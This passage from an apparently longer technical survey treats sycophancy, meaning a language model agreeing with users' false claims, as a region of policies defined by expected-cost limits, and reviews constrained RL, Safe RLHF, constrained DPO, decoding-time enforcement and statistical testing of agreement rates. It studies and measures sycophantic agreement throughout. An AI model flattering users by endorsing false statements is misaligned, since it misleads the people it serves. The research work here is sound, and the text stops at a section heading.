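The third row shows harm. The last column is the average of the columns for A and B, so a single coin toss at the start mixes occupancy measures, whereas a toss before each reply mixes response probabilities. Any policy's expected cost is the sum over the rows of frequency times cost, so it is linear in the occupancy measure, and a limit on it gives a convex set of occupancy measures.

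A provider doesn't need two models to get the last column. Szepesvári proves that some policy which looks only at the current state has the same occupancy measure as any given policy, including one that relies on memory or a toss at the start. The construction divides each entry by the total for its state:

π′(a|s) = ν(s, a) / Σ_{a′} ν(s, a′).

In the last column, the resulting policy agrees with the first question half the time. After agreeing, it corrects itself with probability 0.5/(0 + 0.5) = 1, and after correcting, it agrees with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0) = 1. One network can do this because the second prompt contains its first reply. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* shows that policies of this kind are enough to achieve the best constrained result in problems with countably many states and actions, not only finite ones, which would cover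 conversations of any finite length.

Harm appears as a single row only because the state records whether the model agreed the first time. If the state were just "second question", no cost for the second reply alone could separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. Similarly, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trace the duality gap in their peak-cost problem to the fact that the highest cost in a sequence isn't linear in the occupancy measure. It becomes linear if the state includes the highest cost so far, because each rise in the peak is then a cost of the step where it occurs.

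### What should the limit count?

"5% of responses" can mean more than one thing in a conversation. In the earlier example, where half of the users who received a correction then insisted, the example model agreed 0.21 times per conversation, which was 13.8% of its replies. A limit on agreements per conversation is an ordinary expected-cost constraint. So is a limit of 5% on the share of replies, if each agreement costs 0.95, every other reply costs −0.05, and the expected total may not exceed 0. But under the second constraint, 19 correct replies offset one agreement, so a model could meet the limit by prolonging its conversations.

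Discounting is harder to justify for a definition. With γ = 0.9, agreeing in the tenth reply counts 39% as much as agreeing in the first, although bad advice does as much harm at the end of a conversation as at the beginning. Since conversations end, a developer can avoid this by setting γ = 1.

An expected-cost limit also applies from the start of the conversation and may not hold from a later point. Suppose a policy agrees with the first question in 5% of conversations, and always agrees with the second if it agreed with the first. Harm occurs in 5% of conversations, which meets a 5% limit, but it is certain once the policy has agreed with the first question. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) proves the related result that, under limits on the expected frequencies of states and actions, the only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan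 is optimal from whatever point the agent has reached. Limits on each actual sequence of events avoid this problem.

A developer who sets several limits at once may leave no policy that meets them all. For randomised policies, checking this is a linear problem in the occupancy measure, with one equation for each state plus the limits. Szepesvári shows that the check is NP-hard for deterministic policies, which include every model under greedy decoding, so no known method is fast in all cases. The proof uses a limit to encode the search for a round trip that visits every city once. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves home, and the discount factor γ is ½. With four cities, it earns 1.067 in total if it returns home every four steps, 1.143 if it returns every three, and 1 if it never returns. Requiring exactly the four-step total therefore leaves only the policies that make the full tour.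 The 5% region is never empty, because it always contains the policy that never agrees.

### Feasible sets and trust regions

Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, is the training method that Achiam and colleagues propose. To get from the current policy π_k to the next one, it looks for the policy with the greatest estimated improvement in reward that satisfies two kinds of limit:

J_{C_i}(π) ≤ d_i for every i, and average KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ.

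The method estimates J_{C_i}(π) from samples of the current policy π_k's behaviour, and averages the KL divergence over the states that π_k visits. The limits on J_{C_i}(π) define the feasible set, and the limit on the KL divergence defines the trust region. The trust region is needed because estimates based on π_k become unreliable for policies far from π_k.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the method and describes the trust region as a ball in policy space. The trust region has the same formula as a divergence ball around a reference model, but its centre moves after every update. Suppose a model starts by agreeing with insistent users 3% of the time, and each update may change its responses to them by at most 0.01 nats. Seven updates can raise the rate to 37%. By then the model is about 0.67 nats from where it started, although no single update broke the limit.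 A policy outside the trust region is out of reach only for the current update, unlike a policy outside the feasible set, which is never permitted.

Because CPO relies on estimates, an update can also leave the feasible set. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost exceeds the limit by at most

√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest amount, in any state, by which following the new policy for one step changes the expected total cost. For single prompts γ is 0, so the excess is 0 too. The estimate is exact in that case, because the policy has no influence on which prompts arrive. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 1.27. A model that agreed at every turn would have a cost of 10, so a limit of 5% of that maximum would guarantee only about 18%.

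This is a worst case. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that in theory never breaks the limits, but it takes very small steps, so they use a trust region instead. In their tests on simulated walking robots, CPO enforced the constraints. But training a model towards a feasible set does not by itself guarantee that the finished model is in it.

### Can a reward pick out a set of policies?

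The constrained problem consists of a reward and a constraint set. If a reward could replace the set, a developer could define a behaviour by a reward alone. Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can express everything we mean by goals and purposes.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, test this idea on tasks defined by a "set of acceptable policies". The set can be any non-empty collection of deterministic policies, so in the unit square it is one or more of the corners. They imagine Alice, who has such a set in mind, and Bob, who learns by maximising whatever reward she gives him. The reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state. The reward captures Alice's set if all the acceptable policies earn the highest possible return and every other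 policy earns less.

In one of their counterexamples there are two states and two actions, and the task is to act differently in the two states. In the unit square, the acceptable policies are (1, 0), which agrees only with insistent users, and (0, 1), which agrees only with neutral ones. The unacceptable ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Let u be the extra return from agreeing with insistent users and v the extra return from agreeing with neutral ones. Relative to never agreeing, the four policies earn:

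| Policy | Acceptable? | Extra return |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees only with insistent users | Yes | u |
| Agrees only with neutral users | Yes | v |
| Never agrees | No | 0 |
| Always agrees | No | u + v |

The two acceptable policies earn a total of u + v, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Because these totals are always equal, no choice of u and v can make each acceptable policy earn more than either unacceptable one.

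The reverse of this task is common, even if the task itself may look artificial. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A language model that may use British or American spelling, but must use the same one with everybody, poses the same problem. A reward that scores each response separately can favour one spelling, but it can't favour consistency across responses.

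Their other counterexample has two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. They earn the same return under any reward, so no reward can rank one above the other. An expected-cost limit can't separate them either. This is the same problem that arises with prompts that have zero weight.

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less similar to one another. Even when a suitable reward exists for each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both. If users' reactions are part of the environment, a reward that expresses a task for one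 group of users may fail to do so for another.

Many of these failures come from requiring all acceptable policies to be optimal. Suppose every policy is acceptable except the one that always agrees. If the other three corners are all optimal, then u and v are both 0, and always agreeing is optimal too. But if u = v = −1, the three acceptable policies earn 0, −1 and −1, and the unacceptable one earns −2, so a threshold between −1 and −2 separates them. Abel and colleagues treat separation by a threshold as a second, looser way for a reward to capture a set.

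The 5% region also has to be defined in the looser way, by a threshold on average reward. The policies that maximise an average reward always form a corner, an edge or the whole of the unit square, so they can never form the triangle that makes up the 5% region. The threshold definition needs only one reward, −1 for each agreement, and a lower limit of −0.05 on its average. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) likewise shows that a fixed reward for each state and action can't express every goal in a wider class that includes constrained problems.

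### Are the counterexamples reasonable goals?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, respond by asking which goals a Markov reward can express. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. A Markov reward can express the preference exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth is that adding the same first step to two histories may weaken or remove the preference between them but may not reverse it.

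The goal of acting differently in the two states breaks the fifth axiom. If the model agreed in the first state, correcting is better in the second, and if it corrected in the first, agreeing is better in the second. So whichever second action is preferred on its own, putting one of the two first steps before it reverses the preference. The unreachable-state example instead violates an assumption, because Bowling and colleagues rank policies only by the histories they produce, and the two policies produce the same histories.

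Their response explains these failures but doesn't remove them. They note that later work by Abel and others resolves the first counterexample by enlarging the state, so that the reward for the second action can depend on the first. Within a conversation, a language model's prompt already includes its earlier replies, so a reward could check that the model's spelling is consistent from one reply to the next. This wouldn't help when the two prompts come from different users, because neither prompt contains the model's reply to the other.

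Bowling and colleagues also show that constrained problems can break two of the standard axioms. One of these is independence, which requires that a preference between A and B survive mixing each of them equally with some third option C. The 5% limit gives an easy example:

| Option | Agreement rate | Helpfulness | Meets the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 0.60 | Yes |
| B | 8% | 0.80 | No |
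| C | 0% | 0.50 | Yes |
| Half A, half C | 2% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 4% | 0.65 | Yes |

A is preferable to B because B breaks the limit. After mixing, both options meet the limit and the one containing B is more helpful, so the preference reverses. There is a similar counterexample to continuity, the axiom that some mixture of the best and worst options is as good as the one in between.

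This is a real objection to treating a constrained problem as one coherent goal. If 5.1% agreement is unacceptable however helpful the policy is, while 4.9% needs no further improvement, that difference needs a justification. The objection matters much less for a definition, which sorts policies into two groups without ranking them. A legal speed limit would fail the same axioms, but it can still be used to classify drivers as speeding or not.

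Bowling and colleagues also object that if a set of policies defines the goal, as in Abel's approach, an intelligent agent has little left to work out, because it only has to execute one of them. This is a fair criticism of a theory of goals, but it doesn't apply to a definition of sycophancy, which isn't supposed to give the model something to achieve.

### Several limits at once

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) defines the acceptable policies as those whose returns under several rewards all reach stated lower bounds. This definition uses the constraints of a constrained Markov decision process but has no objective to maximise. It is the closest of these formulations to a behaviour region.

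Two rewards are enough to express the task of acting differently in the two states. In Miura's solution, each time the agent takes the second action, one reward is 1 and the other is −1. Their discounted sums must be at least 2 and −8 respectively, so the discounted number of times the agent takes that action must be between 2 and 8. If the states alternate and γ is 0.9, that number is 0 for a policy that never takes the action, 10 for one that always does, and 4.7 or 5.3 for the two policies that take it in only one state. In the unit square, the equivalent rule would require an average agreement rate between 25% and 75%.

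Miura also gives the exact conditions for such limits to exist. When there are finitely many acceptable policies, a finite set of limits can separate them from the unacceptable ones if and only if no unacceptable policy's occupancy measure is a mixture of the acceptable policies' occupancy measures. A single reward with one threshold is enough if and only if no mixture of acceptable policies matches a mixture of unacceptable ones. One reward fails in the example because the equal mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the equal mixture of (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both (0.5, 0.5).

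Several limits together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. This is because a deterministic policy is a corner of the set of possible occupancy measures, and mixing other policies never produces a corner. The number of limits needed is at most the number of unacceptable policies, though one limit often excludes many of them. This bound can be large, since 20 prompts with two possible responses each already give more than a million deterministic policies. Miura leaves an algorithm for finding the limits to future work.

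The result is less useful for language models, which normally sample their responses. The rule "between 25% and 75%" allows the policy at (0.5, 0.5), which treats the two kinds of user identically. If the developer adds that policy to the unacceptable ones, no set of limits can exclude it while allowing the two acceptable policies, because it is a mixture of them. The same problem limits Galozy's result about policies that show a dependence. Limits on expected costs always give convex sets of occupancy measures, but "acts differently in the two states" isn't a convex requirement once policies can randomise.

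### Limiting a reward and defining a behaviour

In safe reinforcement learning, the agent looks for the policy in the feasible set that earns the most reward. When the reward favours the action that the constraint limits, that policy tends to be on the boundary. With the reward for agreeing with insistent users, it was the policy at (0.10, 0), which uses the whole 5% allowance on the users who press hardest. Someone who sets a limit for a reward-maximising agent should therefore expect the agent to reach it, and choose the number accordingly. A definition of a behaviour involves no reward, so the policy at (0.10, 0) and the policy that never agrees are equally good examples of the behaviour.

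A definition can also describe unwanted behaviour. Researchers who need a sycophantic model to test a detector could use the region "agrees with insistent users in at least 30% of responses", which contains the example model. This region has the same formula as a safety constraint, but with the inequality reversed, and is still a half-space.

Reversing several limits together is harder. Suppose good behaviour requires agreement rates of at most 5% with insistent users and at most 5% with neutral ones. If we plot each policy by its two rates, the policies that meet both limits form a small square in the corner. The policies that break at least one limit form an L-shaped region, which isn't convex. For example, policies at (0.08, 0) and (0, 0.08) both count as bad, but an equal mixture of them is at (0.04, 0.04), which counts as good. So a developer can describe the good behaviour with two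 expected-cost limits but can't describe its absence with any number of them.

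## How is a model trained into the region?

The example model agrees with false statements in 20% of its responses when the two classes of prompt are equally common, so it must change to enter the 5% region. Training it to answer "No" to everything would bring it into the region but make it useless for any other purpose. Developers usually want a policy that meets the limit and otherwise stays as close as possible to the model they started from. If KL divergence measures closeness, that policy has an explicit formula. Most methods of training under an expected-cost limit approximate this policy, or a version of it that also takes a reward into account.

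### The nearest policy in the region

The information projection of a reference model onto a region is the policy in the region with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt, with s(y) as the yes-or-no scorer for agreement, the problem is to minimise

Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) subject to Σ_y π(y) s(y) ≤ c.

The standard approach is to add a penalty of λ Σ_y π(y) s(y), where λ ≥ 0 is a multiplier, and minimise the total over all distributions. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = −λ s(y) + constant, or

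π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(−λ s(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The projection multiplies the probability of every agreeing response by exp(−λ) and then rescales everything. The various ways of agreeing keep their relative frequencies, and so do the various ways of correcting the user.

The multiplier should be just large enough to meet the limit. If the reference model agrees with probability p, which is above c, then

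λ = log[p(1 − c) / (c(1 − p))].

Reducing the rate of agreement from 20% to 5% requires a λ of log 4.75, or 1.56, which multiplies the weight of each agreeing response by 0.21. Agreeing responses then have a total weight of 0.042, against 0.80 for all other responses, so they make up 5% of the total. The divergence from the reference model is 0.094 nats. If the reference model already meets the limit, λ is 0 and nothing changes.

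As λ grows without bound, the probability of agreement goes to zero and the projection approaches the reference model's distribution conditional on not agreeing. Its divergence from the reference model is then log(1/0.8), or 0.223 nats, so removing the last 5 percentage points of agreement adds more divergence than removing the first 15. The multiplier λ is the rate at which the divergence rises as the limit is tightened. At a limit of 5%, it is 1.56 nats per unit of probability, or about 0.016 nats per percentage point.

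### One multiplier for all prompts

An expected-cost limit over many prompts has a single multiplier, λ, which cuts the odds of agreement by the same factor on every prompt. In the example model, if insistent and neutral users are equally common, reducing average agreement to 5% requires λ = 1.75. Agreement with insistent users then falls from 38% to 9.6%, and agreement with neutral users from 2% to 0.35%, so the model still agrees with insistent users nearly twice as often as the average. An every-prompt limit has a separate multiplier for each prompt.

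| Limit | Multiplier | Insistent prompts | Neutral prompts | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38% | 2% | 0 |
| 5% on average | 1.75 for both | 9.6% | 0.35% | 0.109 nats |
| 5% on each prompt | 2.45 for insistent, 0 for neutral | 5% | 2% | 0.152 nats |
| No agreement | Infinite for both | 0% | 0% | 0.249 nats |

The average limit makes the model agree less often with neutral users, although nobody had complained about its answers to them. This happens because removing a rare behaviour adds little KL divergence. A developer who cares mainly about insistent users should reflect that in the input distribution or the averaging rule, since the projection will otherwise reduce agreement wherever doing so adds the least KL divergence.

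### Fitting a network to the target

The projection is a distribution, and a developer still needs a network that produces it. In their 2020 work on controlled text generation, Khalifa and colleagues treated defining the distribution and training the network as separate problems. They defined the target as the information projection of GPT-2 onto a set of constraints, then trained a network to imitate it.

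For targets on proportions the formula is the same, but the multiplier can have either sign. To raise the share of biographies about women from 7.4% to 50%, the target gives each of them 12.5 times its old weight relative to the others. Khalifa and colleagues find such weights by sampling texts from the reference model, reweighting the sample and adjusting the multipliers until the weighted averages match the requirements. They also cite a result from information geometry that any other distribution c meeting the same equality constraints satisfies

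KL(c‖π_ref) = KL(c‖π\*) + KL(π\*‖π_ref),

where π\* is the projection. A model that reaches the right proportion but also changes its style has therefore moved further than it had to, by exactly its divergence from the projection.

To train the network, they sample a text from a proposal model and raise the text's log-probability in proportion to its target weight divided by its probability under the proposal. The proposal starts as GPT-2, and the current network replaces it whenever the network is closer to the target than the proposal is. Updating the proposal matters for rare features. Only about 8 in 100,000 texts from GPT-2 contained the word "Wikileaks", so a fixed proposal would almost never produce an example.

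Khalifa and colleagues compared this with training on rewards, using 17 constraints of the kind that every text must satisfy. When the requirement was a "very positive" text, training on the reward alone produced strings of repeated praise. With a KL penalty, as in RLHF, two sentences made up about 80% of 10,000 samples. The optimisation must have caused this collapse, because the penalised objective's best policy also keeps the relative frequencies of all the positive texts.

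Their own method kept more variety but didn't fully reach the targets. It reached a 36% share of women, which corresponds to a weight of about 7 instead of 12.5. When they also required every biography to be about a given profession, between 75% and 93% were, and women's share was between 29% and 38%. Failures can persist partly because the training minimises the KL divergence from the target to the network. In that direction, a network that breaks an absolute rule in 25% of texts can be only 0.29 nats from the target.

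### Limits on final answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model might spend several paragraphs taking the claim about the Great Wall seriously and then reject it. If only the verdict matters, the constraint should apply to the distribution of verdicts, whatever reasoning led to them.

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, develop this version. (They also proposed the coherent models described earlier.) A function E extracts the final answer z from a full response y, and the probability of an answer is the total probability of all the responses that lead to it:

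ν_π(z|x) = Σ_{y: E(y) = z} π(y|x).

The constraint limits the average of a penalty c(z) over this distribution. The nearest policy that satisfies the constraint multiplies each response's old probability by exp(−λ c(E(y))), so lines of reasoning that reach the same verdict keep their relative frequencies.

Adding up the probabilities of all the reasoning that leads to one answer is impossible in practice, so Mohri and colleagues recast the problem as a game between the policy and a target distribution over answers. For a safety or fairness limit, the target is the information projection of the policy's current answers onto the permitted set, which the policy then learns to imitate. The algorithm samples several responses to each prompt, gives each a reward of −λ c(E(y)), updates the network with GRPO, and raises λ if the average cost is too high.

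GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the sampled group and divides by the group's standard deviation, and this division seems to undermine the algorithm. With only one constraint, multiplying the multiplier λ by ten multiplies both the rewards and their standard deviation by ten, so the update hardly changes. λ then only turns the pressure on or off, when it should set how strong the pressure is. Leaving out the division would fix this.

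Mohri and colleagues used the same framework to train language models to answer consistently across paraphrases, which raised accuracy on school mathematics by between 3 and 9 percentage points in three small models. This is evidence that training on final answers can work. They didn't test the constrained version, so the results don't show whether such training can hold a rate at a chosen limit.

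### Safe RLHF and the moving multiplier

So far the only goal besides the limit has been to stay close to the reference model. Developers usually have a reward to maximise as well. Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF for this purpose in 2023, and it became the standard point of comparison. People compare pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The developer trains a reward model on the first set of judgements and a cost model on the second, and then trains the language model to maximise

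E[r(x, y) − λ c(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The best policy for a given λ multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp((r − λc)/β) and rescales them. After each round, the developer updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(average cost − limit)),

where α is a step size. The multiplier rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while the model is below it.

A moving multiplier has an advantage over a fixed penalty because the developer doesn't have to know how large the reward model's error is. In the earlier example, the reference model agrees with insistent users 3% of the time, and a faulty reward model gives a bonus of 3β for agreement. If each agreement has a cost of 1, a multiplier of 2.47β holds the rate at 5%. If the bonus were 6β, a fixed penalty of 2.47β would leave the rate at 51%, whereas a moving multiplier would rise to 5.47β and hold the rate at 5%. This works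 as long as the cost model detects agreement.

The multiplier's floor at 0 also matters because a negative value would reward a model below the limit for misbehaving and push its misbehaviour rate up to exactly 5%. Huang and colleagues note that an earlier method left out this floor and so may solve a different problem.

The moving multiplier λ can be unstable. In the single-prompt example with no reward and β = 1, suppose the policy adapts perfectly after each update. With a step size of α = 10, the first update raises λ from 0 to 1.5 and lowers agreement from 20% to 5.3%, and λ then rises gradually to 1.56. With α = 60, agreement keeps swinging between under 1% and about 10%. In real training, the policy adapts only partly before the next update, which makes the step size harder to choose.

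Safe RLHF also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a reward model, a cost model and the final language model. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) note in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* that Beaver-v3, a model trained with Safe RLHF, needed eight 80-gigabyte processors. Beaver-v3's developers set the cost limit at −3, although the boundary between safe and unsafe responses in the cost model is 0.

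### Calculating the multiplier in advance

Huang and colleagues avoid the repeated adjustment by finding the multiplier before they train the language model. For each λ, the highest value of the penalised objective is

D(λ) = β E_x log E_{y∼π_ref} exp((r(x, y) + λ h(x, y))/β),

where h is the amount by which a response's safety score exceeds the required average. The right multiplier minimises D over λ ≥ 0. The formula contains only averages over the reference model's responses, so a developer can sample those once, score them, and try as many values of λ as they like without any training.

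In the single-prompt example, with no reward, β = 1 and h = 0.05 − s, the formula becomes D(λ) = 0.05λ + log(0.8 + 0.2e^(−λ)). Its slope is 0.05 minus the agreement rate of the reweighted model, so D reaches its minimum when that rate equals 5%, at λ = 1.56. The minimum value is −0.094, the negative of the projection's divergence. After finding λ, the developer trains the language model once with the reward r + λg, where g is the safety score.

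Huang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, calculating the multipliers from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They set eight required changes in the average safety score, from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 5.4, and trained a model for each. The measured changes were close to the predicted ones, so the trained models nearly met the requirements. Larger multipliers gave safer but less helpful models. This is good evidence that the calculation works when the reference model's samples include the kinds of responses the trained model gives. However, a response with a probability of 0.1% has only a 12% chance of appearing among 128 samples, so the calculation will usually miss such a response to a particular prompt, even if training would make it common.

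The guarantee also depends on the cost model. Huang and colleagues prove that any violation of the limit is at most proportional to the error in the safety scores, provided that the best policy under the true scores also meets the limit under the estimated ones. Du and colleagues point out that this condition is hard to verify.

### Training directly on comparisons

Du and colleagues reduce the number of trained models from three to two. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. DPO uses the fact that the best policy for a reward r satisfies r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt x. The trained model's probabilities therefore give the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt.

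Their method first runs ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons, which gives a model π_r. The best policy for r − λc is then

π(y|x) ∝ π_r(y|x) exp(−λ c(x, y)/β).

This has the same form as the information projection, with π_r as the reference model. Rearranging it gives the cost of a response as (β/λ) log(π_r(y|x)/π(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The method trains π so that these ratios predict which response in each pair people judged more harmful. It can then estimate the new model's average cost, update λ and repeat.

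In most experiments, Du and colleagues fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. On a test set of safety questions, the model with λ = 3 had an average cost of −10.6 and an average reward of 0.14. When π_r was trained on only 1% of the helpfulness comparisons, the cost fell to −12.1 and the reward to −0.69, so a weaker reward signal gave a slightly safer and less helpful model. Beaver-v3 did better on this test set, both by these scores and by GPT-4 evaluation, but the new method did better by the model-based scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Most of the training fitted on a single 96-gigabyte processor.

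They also tried a moving multiplier, starting from the model with λ = 2 and training for another 20 steps. The results on the same safety questions varied widely with the limit:

| Limit on average cost | Measured average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.5 | −12.3 |
| 1.495 | 3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.6 | 5.6 | 1.7 |

A looser limit gave a higher cost and a higher reward, as expected. But raising the limit by 0.005 raised the reward by nearly 6 points, and three of the four models had costs well above their limits. One cost model guided the training and a different one measured the result, which may explain part of the mismatch. The first three models also did worse on both scores than the one with λ fixed at 3, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the moving multiplier improved performance. Because the results are so erratic, we can infer little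 from the limit about which region the trained model is in.

A simpler option is to lower the probability of unwanted responses without setting a target for how often they may occur. SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this by swapping the labels wherever people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, then running DPO on the altered comparisons. It trains only one model, but it performed much worse than Du and colleagues' method in their tests. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so training can succeed while both become rarer and a third response, possibly a harmful one, becomes more common.

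### When is the multiplier method exact?

The multiplier method finds the best permitted policy if two conditions hold. First, the problem must be convex, which it is for expected-cost limits when the developer can choose any policy. Second, some policy must be strictly feasible, meaning that it meets every limit with room to spare. The policy that never agrees does this for the 5% limit, and Du and colleagues argue that a model which refuses harmful questions would do so for a limit on harm. Under these conditions there is no duality gap, as the matching values of −0.094 and 0.094 illustrated.

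A network with a fixed number of parameters can't produce every policy, and the policies it can produce needn't form a convex set. Suppose that training can reach only three policies for the single prompt:

| Policy | Agreement rate | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 0 |
| Cautious model | 4% | 0.200 nats |
| Model that never agrees | 0% | 0.223 nats |

The cautious model is the closest one that meets the 5% limit, but no value of the multiplier λ selects it. Training with a multiplier selects the policy with the lowest value of KL + λ × rate, which is the reference model if λ is below 1.12 and the model that never agrees if λ is above 1.12. At best, the multiplier method gives a lower bound of 0.167 nats on the KL, which is 0.033 less than the closest permitted policy's actual KL of 0.200. Calculating λ in advance wouldn't help, because the value for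 the whole policy space is 1.56, which here selects the model that never agrees.

A provider could close the gap by sending a quarter of requests to the reference model and the rest to the model that never agrees. This mixture agrees 5% of the time and is at most 0.167 nats from the reference model. Du and colleagues prove a guarantee for a similar mixture, a model chosen at random from all the rounds of training, rather than for the final model. The guarantee assumes an unrestricted policy, and its bound grows with the number of possible prompts and responses, so it is far too loose to use for a real language model. They leave the case of a network with limited parameters to future work.

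Other recent papers bound the gap for such networks. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that moving-multiplier methods often fail to converge, and that calculating λ once in advance doesn't give the best policy a network can produce. Their method alternates between training the model with the current multiplier and updating the multiplier. They prove that methods of this type can find the best constrained policy to within an error that depends on how well the network can represent arbitrary policies.

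*ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, reaches a similar conclusion. It assumes that the network's parameters can be set to match any policy to within ν, both in response probabilities and in divergence from the reference model. The size of the gap is then controlled by ν, and there is no gap if ν is 0. For tasks with many steps, *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) gives a bound of Gε/(1 − γ), where ε is the corresponding approximation error, γ is the discount factor and G is a constant. When γ = 0.9, this bound is 10Gε.

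These results offer limited reassurance, because the approximation error for arbitrary policies can't be small. Suppose a policy assigns "yes" or "no" to every prompt of three tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 1.25 × 10^14 such prompts, but a network with 8 billion 16-bit parameters stores only 1.28 × 10^11 bits. There are more ways to assign the answers than there are such networks, so no network matches some of these assignments on every prompt. If a single network has to match the policy on all prompts, ν is therefore at least 1, where the largest possible difference in probabilities is 2.

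The bounds can still be useful if the network needs to approximate only the policies relevant to the problem. Reducing agreement by a constant factor is much simpler than memorising trillions of arbitrary answers. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, predicted and measured safety matched closely, which suggests that the gap was small for their model and single constraint. Nobody seems to have measured this gap directly for a large language model.

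### Enforcing the limit at decoding

A developer can also leave the network unchanged and sample from the information projection exactly by rejecting some responses. The sampler draws a response from the reference model and checks whether it agrees with the false statement. If it doesn't agree, the sampler returns it. If it does, the sampler returns it with probability exp(−λ), and otherwise discards it and draws again. For the single prompt with λ = 1.56, this reduces agreement from 20% to 5% and takes 1.19 draws per answer on average. This method has no approximation error from training, and changing the limit only requires changing λ.

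The projection can also be applied token by token, which avoids discarding whole responses. The probability of each possible next token is multiplied by 1 − (1 − exp(−λ))a, where a is the chance that a response continuing from that token will end up agreeing, and the results are rescaled. If 95% of responses that begin "You're" go on to agree, that opening gets a factor of 0.25, while an opening that leads to agreement 2% of the time gets 0.98. The difficulty is estimating a, since an error early in a response affects everything that follows. Anchored decoding (2026), described earlier, also works token by token, but it limits the divergence from a safe model instead of the rate of a particular event.

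With either approach, the scorer has to run every time somebody uses the model, and the limit applies only to the agreeing responses it detects. Suppose it misses three in ten of them. Out of 100 draws from the reference model, 80 correct the error, 14 agree and are detected, and 6 agree and are missed. Even if the developer discards all 14, 6 of the remaining 86 responses (7%) agree, although the rate measured by the scorer would be zero. No choice of λ can therefore bring the model into the 5% region.

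## How can one tell whether a given model lies in the region?

Training and decoding methods meant to put a model in the region don't guarantee that it ends up there, so a developer still has to test it. In a hypothesis test, the tester assumes the opposite of what they hope to show and looks for data that would be very unlikely if the assumption were true. To show that a model is in the 5% region, they would assume that its agreement rate is above 5%. If they instead assumed that the model was in the region until violations showed otherwise, small tests would be far too easy to pass. For example, a model that agrees in 20% of its responses has a 33% chance of giving five responses in a row without agreeing.

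### Limits on an average

To test a limit on the average rate, the tester draws a prompt from the input distribution μ, has the model answer it once, and scores the response. Each draw is a violation with probability m_μ(π), so the number of violations in n independent draws has a binomial distribution. The standard exact interval for such a rate is the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934). If there are no violations, its one-sided upper limit at 95% confidence is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. With 300 draws, p is 0.99%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives an upper limit of 1.2%.

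For the 5% region, 59 draws without a violation are enough to show that a model lies inside. A model close to the boundary needs many more. When 5% of prompts are insistent, the example model's violation rate is 3.8%, and it takes nearly 2,000 draws to have an 80% chance of showing that this is below 5%. Four violations in 100 draws would give a two-sided interval from 1.1% to 9.9%, so the rate could still be above or below 5%.

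Each draw needs its own prompt. If the tester collected 300 responses to a single prompt, the interval would apply only to that prompt, and the example model could pass or fail depending on whether the prompt was insistent. The tester also has to choose the number of draws in advance, because someone who keeps sampling until the interval looks good will pass too many models.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) turns this procedure into a programming language. A specification is a short program that draws a random prompt, sends it to the model, passes the response to a judge and returns a yes or no. Lumos runs the program n times and computes the interval. Prompts come from a graph. In one specification, each node is a question that might elicit harmful advice, and edges join questions with similar meanings. The program picks a random path of three questions, asks them in turn, and counts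 the conversation as safe only if all three responses are safe. Each conversation counts as one draw, so the interval remains valid even when the model's responses influence its later prompts.

Writing the specification as a program also fixes the input distribution, so someone else can repeat the test. The binomial calculation is valid only if the runs are independent and identical, so Chaudhary and colleagues set rules for the tools involved. For instance, a language model judge must start a fresh session each time and must not change during the test. They also tested Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, on driving scenes. They found with high confidence that its probability of a safe response was at most 10% for right turns in rainy weather.

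### Scoring responses that someone else wrote

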